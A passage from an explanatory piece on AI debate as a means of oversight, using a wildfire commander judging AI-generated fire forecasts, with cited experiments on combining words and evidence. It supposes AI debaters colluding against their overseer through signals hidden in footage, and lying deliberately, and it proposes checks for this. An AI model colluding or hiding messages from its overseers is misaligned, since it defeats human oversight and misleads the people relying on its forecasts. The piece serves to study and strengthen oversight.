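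But two copies of a model have learned from the same data and may make the same mistake about how quickly a forest burns. Suppose 20 per cent of a system's claims are false, and an opponent exposes 80 per cent of those while wrongly discrediting 10 per cent of the true ones. About 5 per cent of the surviving claims are then false. If the opponent shares the system's mistake in half of the cases it would otherwise have exposed, that figure rises to about 14 per cent.

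Using a different model as the opponent may help, but the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues compared mixed teams with teams made up of a single model and found that the mixed teams usually did no better than the best single-model team. The exception was adversarial debate on image tasks, where the mixed team scored 49.6 per cent and the best single-model team 46.0. Models from different developers may also have been trained on much of the same data.

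Courts can appoint an expert who works for neither side. The commander's equivalent could be a fire scientist or a simulator that a separate team built and tested on different fires.

Two AI systems might also cooperate against their overseer, perhaps through signals in the footage that people can't see. Irving and colleagues suggest giving each debater access to the other's internal calculations, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover, though not necessarily easy to refute. This offers no protection if the two systems are cooperating. The overseer could test for favouritism by giving the opponent films with planted errors from several sources, without saying who made them. If the opponent finds the errors in all the films except those made by a copy of itself, the overseer should replace it.

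### Allowing words as well as pictures

A strict visual restriction would also prevent the opponent from using words. The opponent could show fire crossing the road, but it could not explain that the simulator leaves out embers or that the forecast allows for a stronger wind.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *AIM*, compared debates in which AI agents exchanged written arguments, pieces of the original evidence, or both. The pieces were image regions, audio segments or short video clips.

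| Test | Words only | Evidence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images (GQA) | 68.9% | 71.2% | 77.6% |
| Questions about sounds (DCASE) | 47.6% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Questions about videos (NextQA) | 72.4% | 75.2% | 76.4% |

Evidence alone did better than words alone, which gives the visual restriction some support, but combining them worked best on all three tests. On images, accuracy dropped substantially when the other agents were told where to look but not shown the region. The best combination also varied with the question, and a system that chose the form of exchange for each question reached 80.1 per cent on the image test.

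These results are limited evidence about reconstructions, because the agents exchanged pieces of real images and recordings and none of them was trying to deceive the others. On video, adding words to clips gained only 1.2 percentage points.

Verbal explanations are riskier when nobody can challenge them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that when people judged a single adviser's claims, many of their errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can point out what is missing, although long, obfuscated arguments remain a problem. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed the conditions under which some forms of debate remain sound despite such arguments, according to *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026).

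A better rule would allow short statements that the overseer can test with a simulator run, a measurement or a document. It would allow "The fire reaches the road before four if the wind is above 24 km/h" because one or two runs can check it. It would exclude "Our forecast is the best available" unless the system also supplied its record on past fires. The system could also report that the road closed in 300 of 1,000 runs, which no single film can show. The opponent could reply that all 1,000 runs assumed a wind below 24 km/h.

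The commander would still have to judge the exchange, and may favour whichever side fits what they already believe. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If the commander's opinion is still changing with every new statement when time runs out, the debate hasn't settled the question, and taking another road is safer.
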